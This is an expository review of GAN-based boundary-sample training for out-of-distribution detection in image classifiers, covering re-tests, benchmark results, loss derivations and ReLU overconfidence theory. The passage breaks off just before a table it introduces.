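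The choice of test images may also have made detection easier. Lee and colleagues shrank the LSUN and TinyImageNet images to 32 by 32 pixels to match the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of OOD detectors, excludes widely used resized versions of these two datasets because their obvious artifacts make detection trivial. A detector can score well on such images by reacting to traces of the resizing, regardless of what the images show.

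The images in the original experiments may have had the same flaw, and the pattern of the gains is consistent with this. With ordinary training, each classifier's TNR95 was about the same on all three OOD datasets. With joint training, the SVHN classifier's TNR95 was about 9 points higher on the two shrunken datasets than on the third, and the CIFAR-10 classifier's was 10 to 14 points higher. The datasets also differ in content, so resizing is only one possible reason for the difference.

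### Calibration on familiar images

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues also measured calibration in the usual sense. They give the ECE of the VGGNet classifiers, computed with 20 bins:

| Training | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.45% | 5.30% |
| Joint | 14.62% | 5.13% |
| Ordinary, then temperature scaling | 7.07% | 2.80% |
| Joint, then temperature scaling | 6.19% | 1.39% |

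Joint training lowered the ECE in every case. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the ECE by about 4 points, while temperature scaling alone lowered it by more than 11 and needs no generator or retraining. Combining the two gave the lowest error on both datasets.

If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence would be nearly 99%, although it was right 80% of the time. This would fit the rounding explanation for its odd AUROC. The jointly trained classifier's average confidence would be 96%, with an accuracy of 81%.

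All these figures come from familiar test images, so they do not measure whether the classifier is suitably unsure about unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich devised a test for this in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, mixing equal numbers of familiar and OOD images and counting every prediction on an OOD image as a mistake. On this mixture, a temperature-scaled CIFAR-10 classifier had a root-mean-square calibration error of 19.4%, and fine-tuning on real outliers reduced it to 9.3%. They did not report this error for a GAN-trained classifier.

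### The re-test

In the same paper, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich independently tested joint training. They used Lee and colleagues' published code to train a Wide Residual Network, a more accurate design than the VGGNet. They trained one copy in the ordinary way and one together with a GAN.

They kept the default settings and used a single network for all the OOD test sets, so that each set would be new to it. According to them, Lee and colleagues had trained and tuned a new network for each test set. For CIFAR-10, they used three sets of artificial images, including Gaussian noise and computer-drawn blobs, and five sets of real images, including SVHN, LSUN and the similar-looking CIFAR-100.

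Finally, they fine-tuned the GAN-trained network on real outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large, varied collection of web images, after removing images that also appear in CIFAR. The last column of the table therefore shows the combined effect of the GAN and real outliers.

| Classifier | Measure | Ordinary training | With GAN | With GAN, then real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC (higher is better) | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
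| CIFAR-10 | AUPR (higher is better) | 51.1 | 59.0 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | False alarms (lower is better) | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC (higher is better) | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUPR (higher is better) | 27.4 | 33.0 | 44.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | False alarms (lower is better) | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |

The false-alarm figure is the share of familiar images that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich call it FPR95, but the FPR95 defined earlier fixes the share of familiar images accepted, so subtracting their figure from 100% does not make it comparable to the original TNR95. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the share of flagged images that really are OOD, averaged over thresholds. Their tests used one OOD image for every five familiar ones, so a detector that guesses at random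 would have an AUPR of about 17%.

On CIFAR-10, the GAN raised the AUROC by 1.5 points and the AUPR by 8, but it also raised the false-alarm rate by 5. AUPR can improve while the false-alarm rate gets worse because AUPR depends heavily on the images flagged first, which have the lowest confidence. The false-alarm rate is measured at a threshold high enough to catch 95% of OOD images, including those that the classifier is quite sure about. The GAN apparently made the easier OOD images stand out more but did not help with the most deceptive ones, which probably matter most for a safety application.

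Fine-tuning on real outliers had a much larger effect. It cut the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 to less than a third of its previous value.

A gain of 1.5 points is also small compared with the differences between ordinary networks. The same paper contains two other sets of baseline results, from Wide Residual Networks trained in the ordinary way with different code. Their average AUROC was 89.3% and 84.4% on CIFAR-10, and 73.1% and 77.6% on CIFAR-100. The GAN-trained network scored 89.6% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the better baseline, and 69.3% on CIFAR-100, below both. Changing the details of ordinary training evidently mattered more than adding the generator.

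The re-test did not cover the SVHN classifier, where joint training had worked best, but ordinary training was strong there too. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, a Wide Residual Network trained the ordinary way on SVHN had an AUROC of 98.0% against CIFAR-10 and 97.8% against LSUN, compared with 97.6% and 99.6% for the jointly trained VGGNet. The newer network had about eight times as many training images, so this is not a fair comparison of the methods. It does suggest that most of the original improvement on SVHN made up for a weakness of the original baseline.

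The re-test may have put the method at a disadvantage by using the default settings, which were not necessarily suited to a different network or to CIFAR-100, a dataset Lee and colleagues had not used. GANs are sensitive to such settings, so another value of β might have given a better result. But a user would have to find that value without seeing the OOD inputs in advance.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich chose the settings for their own method using artificial outliers, such as familiar images cut into 16 patches and shuffled, or the average of two familiar images. They did not tune the GAN method this way, so it is unknown how well it would perform if tuned fairly. They also warn that their results are not directly comparable with the GAN method's original results.

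Variety probably explains why real outliers succeeded when SVHN images had failed in the original experiments. When Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from CIFAR-100, its AUPR was 78.5% with ten classes of outliers, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. The number of images mattered less. Their experiments often used only about 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images, and limiting the outliers to 50,000 images from that dataset made detection only negligibly worse.

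They conclude that training needs neither synthetic outliers nor outliers carefully chosen to lie close to the data, as long as the real outliers are diverse. This weakens the practical case for a generator where a diverse set of real outliers is available, but not where there is none, as may happen with specialised medical or industrial images.

### Standing in current benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues designed OpenOOD v1.5 to remove the kinds of problems described above. It evaluates 40 methods on common datasets, and the OOD images used for tuning share no classes with those used for testing. Scores on the smaller datasets are averages over three training runs. The benchmark also distinguishes "near" OOD images, which resemble the training data but show other classes, from "far" ones such as digits and textures. Boundary samples should help most with near images.

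The benchmark does not include the GAN method of Lee and colleagues. Its entries labelled "Lee et al., 2018" refer to a different technique with the same first author, which measures distances between a classifier's internal features. Some related methods do appear. OpenGAN trains a GAN on the classifier's internal features and uses the discriminator itself as the detector. VOS, short for virtual outlier synthesis, models those features with Gaussian distributions and draws artificial outliers from the low-probability regions. Outlier Exposure is the method of fine-tuning on real outliers. The AUROCs for near and far OOD images are:

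| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence threshold | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 |
| OpenGAN | 53.7 / 54.6 | 66.0 / 67.9 | 59.8 / 73.2 |
| VOS | 87.7 / 90.8 | 80.9 / 81.3 | 82.5 / 91.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 | 88.3 / 81.4 | 84.8 / 89.0 |

OpenGAN was close to chance on CIFAR-10, where its far-OOD score had a standard deviation of 15.5 points across runs. Joint training discards the discriminator and changes the classifier instead, so this result is not evidence against it. VOS is more similar to joint training because it also trains the classifier on artificial outliers from the edge of the data. It performed almost the same as ordinary training, except on far-OOD images with CIFAR-100.

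Zhang and colleagues found that even real outliers helped mainly when the test images resembled them. On the far images for ImageNet-200, Outlier Exposure did slightly worse than ordinary training.

Researchers who generate outliers have meanwhile moved to other tools, such as diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise. *What Information Matters?* (2026) describes diffusion models as widely used and lists joint training with a GAN as an example of an earlier approach. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) compares its method with two diffusion-based methods, Dream-OOD and NCIS, which it treats as the state of the art.

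*Beyond Empirical Support* (Sun and Liu, 2026) compares the GAN method with newer ways of synthesising outliers, using a ResNet-34 classifier. The GAN method came last on both of the paper's image benchmarks. With 100 ImageNet classes as training data, its average AUROC was 67.0%, compared with 97.0% for the best method. On CIFAR-100, its average was 69.2%, compared with 97.4% for the best.

These gaps are too large to dismiss, but they do not measure the value of boundary samples alone. Several of the newer methods generate their outliers with Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a vast number of outside images, whereas Lee and colleagues' generator was trained only on the classifier's own training set. Sun and Liu also give no result for an ordinarily trained classifier with a confidence threshold, so their tables do not show whether the GAN improved on ordinary training.

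## Do the generated samples lie near a boundary, and which one?

Joint training is meant to work because the generated samples lie at the edge of the training data. Lee and colleagues supported this claim with pictures of the samples. When other researchers repeated the test under stricter conditions, the samples covered only part of the edge. "Boundary" can also mean two different places, and the KL term in the generator's loss affects them differently.

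### Support boundary and decision boundary

In a simple two-dimensional example, two classes form round clouds of points, each with a radius of 3 units. One cloud is centred at −4 on the horizontal axis and the other at 4, so the gap between them is 2 units wide. The support boundary consists of the circles around the two clouds, since training data occur only inside them. The decision boundary is the vertical line halfway between the clouds, where the classifier switches from one class to the other.

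A good detector should flag the points at 0 and −8, which are both 1 unit from the data. The point at 0 is in the middle of the gap between the two clouds, exactly on the decision boundary, but the point at −8 is on the outer side of the left cloud, 8 units from the boundary.

An ordinary classifier treats these two points very differently. Suppose its logit for the right-hand class exceeds its logit for the left-hand class by x, the horizontal position. It then gives these predictions:

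| Point | x | Probability of the left-hand class | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the gap | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Centre of the left cloud | −4 | 0.98 | 1.33 |
| Outer side of the left cloud | −8 | 0.9997 | 3.31 |

The KL term is lowest in the gap, so it moves generated samples there. It is even higher on the outer side of the cloud than in the middle, because this classifier becomes more confident with distance from the decision boundary. Training the classifier on OOD samples from the outer side would lower the term there, but until then the term pushes generated samples away from that area.

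The KL term is also zero along the whole decision boundary, including points hundreds of units above or below the clouds, so the GAN term has to keep the samples near the data.

With more than two classes, a sample that lies between two of them can still have a high KL term. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives two classes 0.49 each and the other eight 0.0025 each. The KL term is then 2.63, which is higher than the 1.85 for a prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. An image halfway between a cat and a dog would therefore score poorly if the classifier gave almost no probability to the other eight classes. The KL term is low only for inputs that leave all ten classes about equally probable. These may lie where the regions of many classes meet, or outside the data in places where the classifier has already learned to predict nearly equal probabilities.

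### The original demonstrations

Lee and colleagues tested their generator on points from two Gaussian clouds. The generator and the discriminator each had two hidden layers of 500 units, and β was 1. An ordinary GAN produced points in the dense middle of the clouds, while the modified GAN produced points around their edges.

However, Lee and colleagues trained the classifier in this test before the generator rather than alongside it, using the two clouds and OOD points scattered over a square from −10 to 10 along each axis. Its predictions therefore already had low confidence in the area around the clouds when the generator's training began.

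In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar and colleagues object that this makes the test circular. The classifier had already been trained on OOD points close to the data, so the generator probably just reproduced similar points. In real use, nobody would have such points, because the generator is meant to supply them.

The objection is sound for the full method. The demonstration shows that the generator's loss can work when the classifier is already good, which is the case Lee and colleagues assume when they argue for the loss. It does not show that a generator and an untrained classifier can reach that state together.

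Lee and colleagues also ran a version with MNIST digits, again with a classifier trained in advance. The OOD training data were Gaussian noise, which looks nothing like a digit, so the classifier had seen no examples from just outside the data. This makes the objection weaker here, but the result is harder to interpret. The modified GAN's images looked less like digits than an ordinary GAN's, although some still resembled digits. An image that does not look like a digit could lie just outside the data, lie between several digits, or be a failed attempt at a digit, and Lee and colleagues did not measure which.

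### Tests without pre-training

Vernekar and colleagues repeated the two-cloud test with the full joint loss and a classifier that had no prior training. Their clouds had a standard deviation of 1 and were centred at −10 and 10 on the horizontal axis. They counted everything more than three standard deviations from both centres as OOD.

After much tuning, the generator produced points close to the clusters of in-distribution data, but these points covered only part of the clusters' boundary. They were also less varied than Vernekar and colleagues had hoped, and did little to help the classifier detect out-of-distribution inputs.

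The same group ran a three-dimensional version later that year. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) took points from the surface of a sphere, with two classes on diagonally opposite parts. Again, the generated points came close to the data but left much of its edge uncovered. The researchers expect the problem to be worse for images, because a generator that cannot surround such simple data is unlikely to do so in thousands of dimensions.

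Vernekar and colleagues suspect that the samples miss parts of the data's edge because the loss moves them to where the classifier has low confidence but doesn't require them to cover the whole edge. The two-cloud example supports this, since an ordinary classifier has low confidence only in and around the gap between the clouds. But partial mode collapse would produce much the same result. Their experiments used the standard joint loss without the optional pull-away term, which might have improved coverage.

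Both tests also rely on looking at plots. Vernekar and colleagues do not report what share of the edge the samples covered or how much this varied between runs. In the sphere experiment, they were comparing the GAN with their own alternative, which uses a model of the data manifold. Still, the evidence that the samples stay close to the data is stronger than the evidence that they surround it.

### Where the loss has its minimum

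The derivation below gives where the samples would go with unlimited data, networks that can represent any function, and a discriminator that is always optimal. No real training run meets these conditions, but assuming them shows which behaviour comes from the loss itself.

The derivation uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares two distributions P and Q with their average $M = (P+Q)/2$:

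$$JSD(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} KL(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} KL(Q \,\|\, M)$$

It is zero when P and Q are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2, when they do not overlap at all.

With the best possible discriminator, whose formula Goodfellow and colleagues derived, the generator's loss becomes

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_G}\bigl[KL(U \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\bigr] + 2\,JSD(p_{\text{in}}, p_G) - \log 4$$

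Suppose all the generated samples fall where the data density is zero. The JSD is then log 2, so the last two terms cancel and only the KL term remains. If the classifier gives every class equal probability everywhere outside the data, the KL term is also zero. The loss is therefore zero whether the samples lie next to the data or far away.

An optimal discriminator recognises every sample outside the data with certainty, however close it is, so the GAN term does not depend on a sample's distance from the data. This contradicts Lee and colleagues' expectation that the term would be higher for samples far away.

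The result is more favourable when the data thin out gradually, as Gaussian clouds do. Take a fixed classifier that already gives even predictions outside the data, and write KL(x) for its KL term at x. Setting the derivative of the generator's loss with respect to $p_G(x)$ to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the total probability at one, gives

$$p_G(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{e^{\beta\, KL(x) + c} - 1}$$

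The constant c is zero or positive and makes the probabilities add up to one. If they add up to less than one when c = 0, the remaining probability can go anywhere outside the data where the classifier considers all classes equally likely.

The formula describes a reweighted version of the training data. With ten classes, β = 1 and c = 0, generated samples are 0.19 times as dense as the data where the classifier's confidence is 0.91, 1.7 times as dense where it is 0.55, and 32 times as dense where it is 0.19. These figures assume that the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally. Among inputs with the same confidence, the generator produces more of those that are more common in the data.

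For two Gaussian clouds and a classifier that is unsure in their tails, the formula would therefore place most samples in the denser part of the tails, just outside the region where the classifier is confident. Lee and colleagues' demonstration showed this pattern. With an ordinary classifier, which is unsure only near the decision boundary, the formula places a disproportionate share of samples in the gap between the clouds.

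### The minimum when the classifier adapts

Joint training also changes the classifier, so the comparison has to include the classifier's loss. The table assumes ten classes, β = 1, and training inputs that each belong to one class with certainty. It compares three generators, each with an optimal classifier and discriminator: one that stays outside the data, one that copies the data exactly, and one that does each half the time.

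| Generated samples | Classification | β × KL term | GAN term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outside the data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half copies of the data | 0.357 | 0.397 | −0.955 | −0.201 |
| All copies of the data | 0.598 | 0.453 | −1.386 | −0.335 |

The generator that copies the data does better because its total loss is lower. Its samples are useless as OOD examples and keep the classifier's confidence at 0.55, but the drop in the GAN term more than offsets this.

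A larger β makes copying the data less advantageous. At β = 2, the highest value Lee and colleagues tried, the total for a perfect copy is −0.017, only slightly better than staying outside the data. A generator that places a tenth of its samples on the data has a total of 0.107, which is worse than either extreme. A generator that starts outside the data could therefore stay there and never reach the minimum, which is another reason the classifier's prior training may have affected the result.

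In this ideal setting, with sharply bounded data, the loss favours either copying the data or generating samples at any distance outside it. Neither extreme specifically produces samples near the boundary.

Published results suggest that overlap with the data could be a practical problem too. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, list the same scores for the GAN method as Sun and Liu do, but they also include an ordinarily trained classifier:

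| Training data | Method | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary training | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | GAN method | 69.2% | 70.1% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | Ordinary training | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | GAN method | 67.0% | 79.5% |

In this comparison, the GAN method was worse than no special training, and it lowered accuracy by 8 to 9 points. One possible cause is that the generated images overlap with the training images, which would give a classifier of limited capacity contradictory targets. Poor settings or unstable training could also explain the drop, and the scores alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

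### Why real samples may stay close anyway

Supporters of the method can reply that real discriminators are never optimal. A network of limited size computes a fairly smooth function, and Lee and colleagues' procedure updates the discriminator only once per round. Its output may therefore decline gradually with distance from the data instead of dropping straight to zero. Samples far from the data would then have a higher loss than samples nearby, as Lee and colleagues assumed.

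The sphere experiment supports this reply. The training points lay exactly on the surface, so the data density was zero everywhere else. An ideal discriminator would not have pushed the generator toward points near the surface, yet the generated samples lay close to it. Something other than the ideal minimum must have kept them there, and a smooth discriminator is the obvious candidate.

The same issue probably arises with photographs. Researchers commonly assume that real images occupy a low-dimensional part of the space of all possible pixel values. If so, the data density at almost any generated image is essentially zero, and the image's distance from the data depends on how the discriminator behaves in regions it has not learned about.

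But the location of the samples then depends on details that are not in the loss, such as the discriminator's size, learning rate and number of updates. A discriminator with more capacity or more training might even provide less guidance. Two users could therefore minimise the same loss with the same β and get samples at different distances from the data.

### Dai and colleagues' "bad" generator

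Semi-supervised learning has a more developed theory of a similar idea. In *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017) studied a network that serves as both classifier and discriminator. It sorts real inputs into K classes and generated inputs into class K+1. They wanted to know why such networks often classify best when the generated images look poor.

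They first proved that a perfect generator, one that matches the data distribution exactly, need not help at all. For any classifier that fits the labelled examples as well as possible, however badly it does on new ones, a network with unlimited capacity can keep the classifier's predictions among the K real classes and assign a probability of one half to class K+1 everywhere. This also minimises the loss on the unlabelled and generated data, so these data do not rule out any of the bad classifiers.

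Dai and colleagues then define a complement generator, which works in feature space, the values the network computes just before its last layer. The generator covers a bounded region except where real data are dense. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such a generator leads to correct classification throughout the dense areas.

In the proof, each class's logit is a linear function in feature space, and training pushes it to zero or below for every generated sample. Suppose the network mistakes a cat for a dog. The dog logit is then positive for both this cat and a correctly labelled dog, and because it is linear, it is positive everywhere on the line between them. But that line crosses the gap between the classes, which the generator has filled with samples whose dog logit is zero or below. This is a contradiction, so the network cannot make the mistake.

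The proof uses only the samples that lie between classes, although the definition of a complement generator also includes those on the outer side. This makes sense for classification, where the aim is to move the decision boundary into the gap between classes. OOD detection also needs low confidence on the outer side, so the theorem only partly supports Lee and colleagues' method. Moreover, the theorem applies to a network with a reject class, not to one that learns to assign equal probability to each of K classes.

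*How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (2020) criticises the complement generator as too strong an assumption, because the generator would have to produce every possible kind of fake input. The paper argues that classification needs only a much weaker condition, that a generated point's features are a linear combination of those of two real points, at least one of which is labelled. A few samples in the right gap can therefore be enough for classification. They are not enough for detection if the classifier remains confident on the parts of the edge they don't cover.

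Dai and colleagues illustrated their theory with interlocking spirals of points. They built a complement generator by hand, scattering points evenly over a box and removing those that fell on the spirals. The resulting classifier was almost perfect, and its decision boundary always ran through areas with generated points. They also tried feature matching, a GAN variant in which the generator is trained only to match the average features of the data. Many of its samples fell on the spirals, and the rest were scattered nearby.

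They identify two kinds of error that such a generator can cause. The discriminator rejects real inputs if the generator produces too many samples where the real data lie. If the generator leaves some regions without samples, the discriminator's output there depends entirely on how smoothly the network extrapolates. Vernekar and colleagues later found the second problem, incomplete coverage, in Lee and colleagues' method.

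To avoid both errors, Dai and colleagues trained their generator to produce varied samples, avoid regions where the data density is above a threshold, and keep the samples' average features close to those of the data. They estimated the density with a separate model, PixelCNN++. Lee and colleagues replaced that model with the KL term, and the standard version of their method leaves out the pull-away term, which would make the samples more varied.

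The experiments suggest that leaving it out increases classification error. On SVHN, adding the pull-away term to feature matching cut the error from 6.83% to 4.63%. Adding the low-density goal to a later variant lowered the error only from 4.25% to 4.19%. On MNIST, where feature matching already produced realistic digits, the low-density goal reduced the average number of mistakes from 85 to 79.5, though the results varied by about 10 mistakes between runs. So variety helped on SVHN, where the samples were already outside the data, and avoiding dense areas may have helped on MNIST, where many samples still resembled real digits.

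### What measurements would settle the matter?

A useful evaluation of a boundary-sample generator would measure how far its samples are from the data and from a decision boundary, and how much of the edge they cover. Researchers have measured each of these, but for other generators.

Dai and colleagues used PixelCNN++ to check the density of their generated images. For SVHN, the most probable generated image had a log density of −5,809, even without the low-density goal. About 90% of real images scored above −5,622, so they were all more probable than any generated image. This places the samples outside the bulk of the data but does not show how far outside. Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021) also point out in *OMASGAN* that density models sometimes give high probabilities to OOD inputs, which makes them an unreliable guide.

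A more direct test is possible when the true density is known. Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021), in *Boundary of Distribution Support Generator (BDSG)*, defined boundary precision as the share of generated points that fall where the true density is within a chosen low range. Their generator achieved 80% on a two-dimensional example with two clouds of points. In their test, Fence GAN, another GAN designed to surround the data, left the boundary between the clouds incomplete.

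Their loss shows what Lee and colleagues' version lacks. For a generated point B(z), it adds up three quantities:

$$p_g(B(z)) + \lambda_1 \min_j \|B(z) - x_j\| + \lambda_2\, \overline{\left(\frac{\|z - z'\|}{\|B(z) - B(z')\|}\right)}$$

The first quantity is the estimated data density at the point, which is low outside the data. The second is the distance to the nearest training example $x_j$. This distance keeps increasing as the point moves away, so it distinguishes near from far even where the density is zero. The third is the distance between two random vectors z and z′ divided by the distance between the points they produce, averaged over pairs (the bar stands for this average). It becomes large if different vectors produce nearly identical points, which discourages mode collapse. When the researchers removed the third quantity from the two-cloud experiment, mode collapse returned.

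This loss does not distinguish between the two boundaries either, since the gap and the outer side can have the same density and distance from the data. But it favours neither side, whereas the KL term of an ordinary classifier strongly favours the gap.

Precision and coverage can differ widely. In an appendix, Sun and Liu simulated time series with a known boundary, which they defined independently of their method. They divided the boundary into regions and compared four ways of generating outliers, none of which used a GAN:

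| Method | Samples in the boundary band | Average coverage | Coverage of the worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.9% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 29.8% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Kernel density estimate | 30.5% | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| Sun and Liu's method | 62.9% | 23.6% | 1.2% |

Even the best method, which put almost two thirds of its samples in the right band, covered less than a quarter of the boundary on average and hardly any of the worst region. The nearest-neighbour method put more samples in the band than random generation did but covered less of it. A plot with many points close to the data can therefore make coverage look better than it is.

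Liao and colleagues devised a measure of how close an image is to a decision boundary, which would be easy to apply to GAN samples. They change the image's features in small steps, each in a direction that makes the current class less probable, and count the steps until the predicted class switches. A test of Lee and colleagues' samples should use a separately trained classifier. The jointly trained one was trained to give low-confidence predictions on these samples, so they would appear close to a decision boundary wherever they were.

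Liao and colleagues use the measure to create outliers. Their method, BOOD, selects the training images closest to a decision boundary, moves their features slightly past it, and turns the results into images with Stable Diffusion. Dream-OOD also uses Stable Diffusion but starts from features in low-density regions, regardless of where the decision boundaries are. Comparing the two methods therefore roughly compares the two kinds of boundary sample. With CIFAR-100 as training data, BOOD had an average AUROC of 97.4% and Dream-OOD 90.2%. With 100 ImageNet classes, the scores were much closer, at 92.4% for BOOD and 92.0% for Dream-OOD.

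The CIFAR-100 result suggests that samples near a decision boundary can be very useful, but the test is imperfect because features from a low-density region may lie near a boundary by chance, and features pushed across a boundary may end up among the ordinary examples of the neighbouring class. Sun and Liu warn of a similar problem with low-density samples. When they removed the filter that keeps samples close to their intended class, the share of samples whose nearest real image belonged to that class fell from 82% to 38%.

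A cleaner experiment would train otherwise identical classifiers on samples from the gaps only, the outer sides only, or both, and compare their detection scores. This would be easy in two dimensions, where one can place the samples by hand. For images, one would first need a reliable way to tell the two kinds of sample apart.

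## Does low confidence near the data spread to inputs far away?

Boundary samples train the classifier only on the thin layer of inputs they cover, so the method works only if low confidence in that layer carries over to everything beyond it. Lee and colleagues offer the intuition that the effect of the boundary "might propagate to the entire out-of-distribution space". A theorem about the most common kind of network shows that this propagation fails at very large distances. Experiments have given mixed results on whether it also fails at the distances found among images.

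### Why confidence grows with distance

Most image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that such a network assigns some class a probability close to 1 when an input is far enough from the training data in almost any direction.

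1. **The network is affine on finitely many regions.** As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive output, each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The units have only finitely many on-off patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many such regions, and each region is convex. Pooling layers and skip connections do not change this.
2. **Every ray ends up in one region.** Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. A convex region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so a ray that has left a region cannot come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them.
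3. **The steepest logit takes all the probability.** In that last region, the logit of class k is $\alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ holds the weights and $a_k$ is the constant. If $k^*$ is the class with the largest slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$, its probability is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq k^*} e^{\,\alpha \langle v_k - v_{k^*},\, x\rangle + a_k - a_{k^*}}}$$

Every slope difference in the exponents is negative, so each term in the sum shrinks to zero as α grows, and the probability approaches 1.

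The proof fails if two classes tie for the largest slope. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which limits ties to a negligible set of directions. They can hardly imagine normal training producing identical weights, and they know of no way to force it to.

Temperature scaling cannot prevent high confidence far from the training data. It reduces the slopes of the logits but leaves the same class with the largest logit, so the network still becomes certain, but at a greater distance from the data.

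A radial basis function network behaves differently because each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and softmax assigns nearly equal probability to every class. Hein and colleagues also proved this, with an explicit distance beyond which it holds. The overconfidence therefore comes from the architecture, and they conclude that only changing the architecture can remove it completely.

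### An example with two logits

Suppose each input is a single number x. The class "right" has its training data around x = 2, the class "left" has its data around x = −2, and the boundary samples on the right-hand side lie at x = 4. For positive x, a small network computes

$$f_{\text{right}}(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x-2) + c\,\text{ReLU}(x-4), \qquad f_{\text{left}}(x) = 0$$

The right-hand logit climbs to 4 at the data and falls back to 0 at the boundary samples, where the prediction is an even split. This is what the uniformity penalty asks for. Beyond x = 4, the logit changes by c − 2 for each unit of distance. With c = 2.1, the network predicts:

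| x | Right-hand logit | Probability of "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (data) | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| 4 (boundary samples) | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 0.99 |

With c = 1.9, the network would instead assign 99% probability to "left" at x = 50. Only c = 2 keeps the prediction evenly split however large x gets, and training on the boundary samples doesn't favor that value, because the last unit outputs zero at x = 4 whatever c is.

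A thicker layer of samples would help. With c = 2.1, the penalty is 0.001 for a sample at x = 5 but 0.29 for one at x = 20. Samples further out therefore control the slope much better, though samples close to the data are better at marking where the data end.

### Images lie in a box

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a ray leaves the set of valid images after a finite distance. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. For 32-by-32 colour images, this set is a box with sides of length 1, but its opposite corners are about 55 units apart. In the two-logit example, 46 units beyond the last sample were enough to reach 99% confidence.

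Vernekar and colleagues tested the assumption in two dimensions. They used the same two clouds of points as in their GAN experiment, but placed the OOD training points by hand, close around the clouds. They trained a classifier with the confidence loss and tested it on points spread over the whole square from −50 to 50. It was highly confident about many points far from the data. Results were similar with different numbers of hidden units and input dimensions. Networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, had a milder version of the same problem.

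Lee and colleagues had seen low confidence spread across a square of the same size. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues used OOD points that filled a square reaching 20 units from the centre in each direction, whereas Vernekar and colleagues used points that stayed close to the data clusters. If so, the experiment by Lee and colleagues is weak evidence that samples lying only at the edge of the data lower confidence farther away. Vernekar and colleagues, for their part, show their result on a coloured map and do not count how many distant points received high confidence.

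### What happens with images

Hein and colleagues multiplied images of uniform random noise by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. For ordinary classifiers, the median factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 on SVHN. Scaling pushes some pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 1, so they also tested the images with those values clipped back into it. The classifiers were still more than 95% confident on between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets almost nine tenths of the pixel values to their maximum, so most of these images are nearly white. They are still valid inputs, and they look nothing like the training data.

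The same paper shows how little low confidence can spread even over short distances. Hein and colleagues trained one classifier to give uniform predictions on noise images. For another, they searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the input with the highest confidence, and trained on that instead. The neighbourhood included every image whose pixel values differed from the original by at most 0.3. They call the second method adversarial confidence enhanced training, or ACET. The average confidence of the CIFAR-10 classifiers was:

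| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| SVHN | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

A classifier trained to have low confidence on noise gave every class equal probability on new noise images, but a deliberate search found nearby inputs on which it was almost fully confident. The training also lowered its confidence on images of house numbers, but not at all on the photographs of CIFAR-100. These results test spread from far to near, the opposite of the direction that matters for boundary samples, but they show that the effect of OOD training data can stop abruptly.

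Meinke and Hein directly tested the GAN method. Using Lee and colleagues' code, they measured how well the jointly trained classifier distinguishes familiar images from uniform noise. In a harder version of the test, they searched a region around each of 200 noise images for the input that gave the highest classifier confidence. The table gives AUROC in percent.

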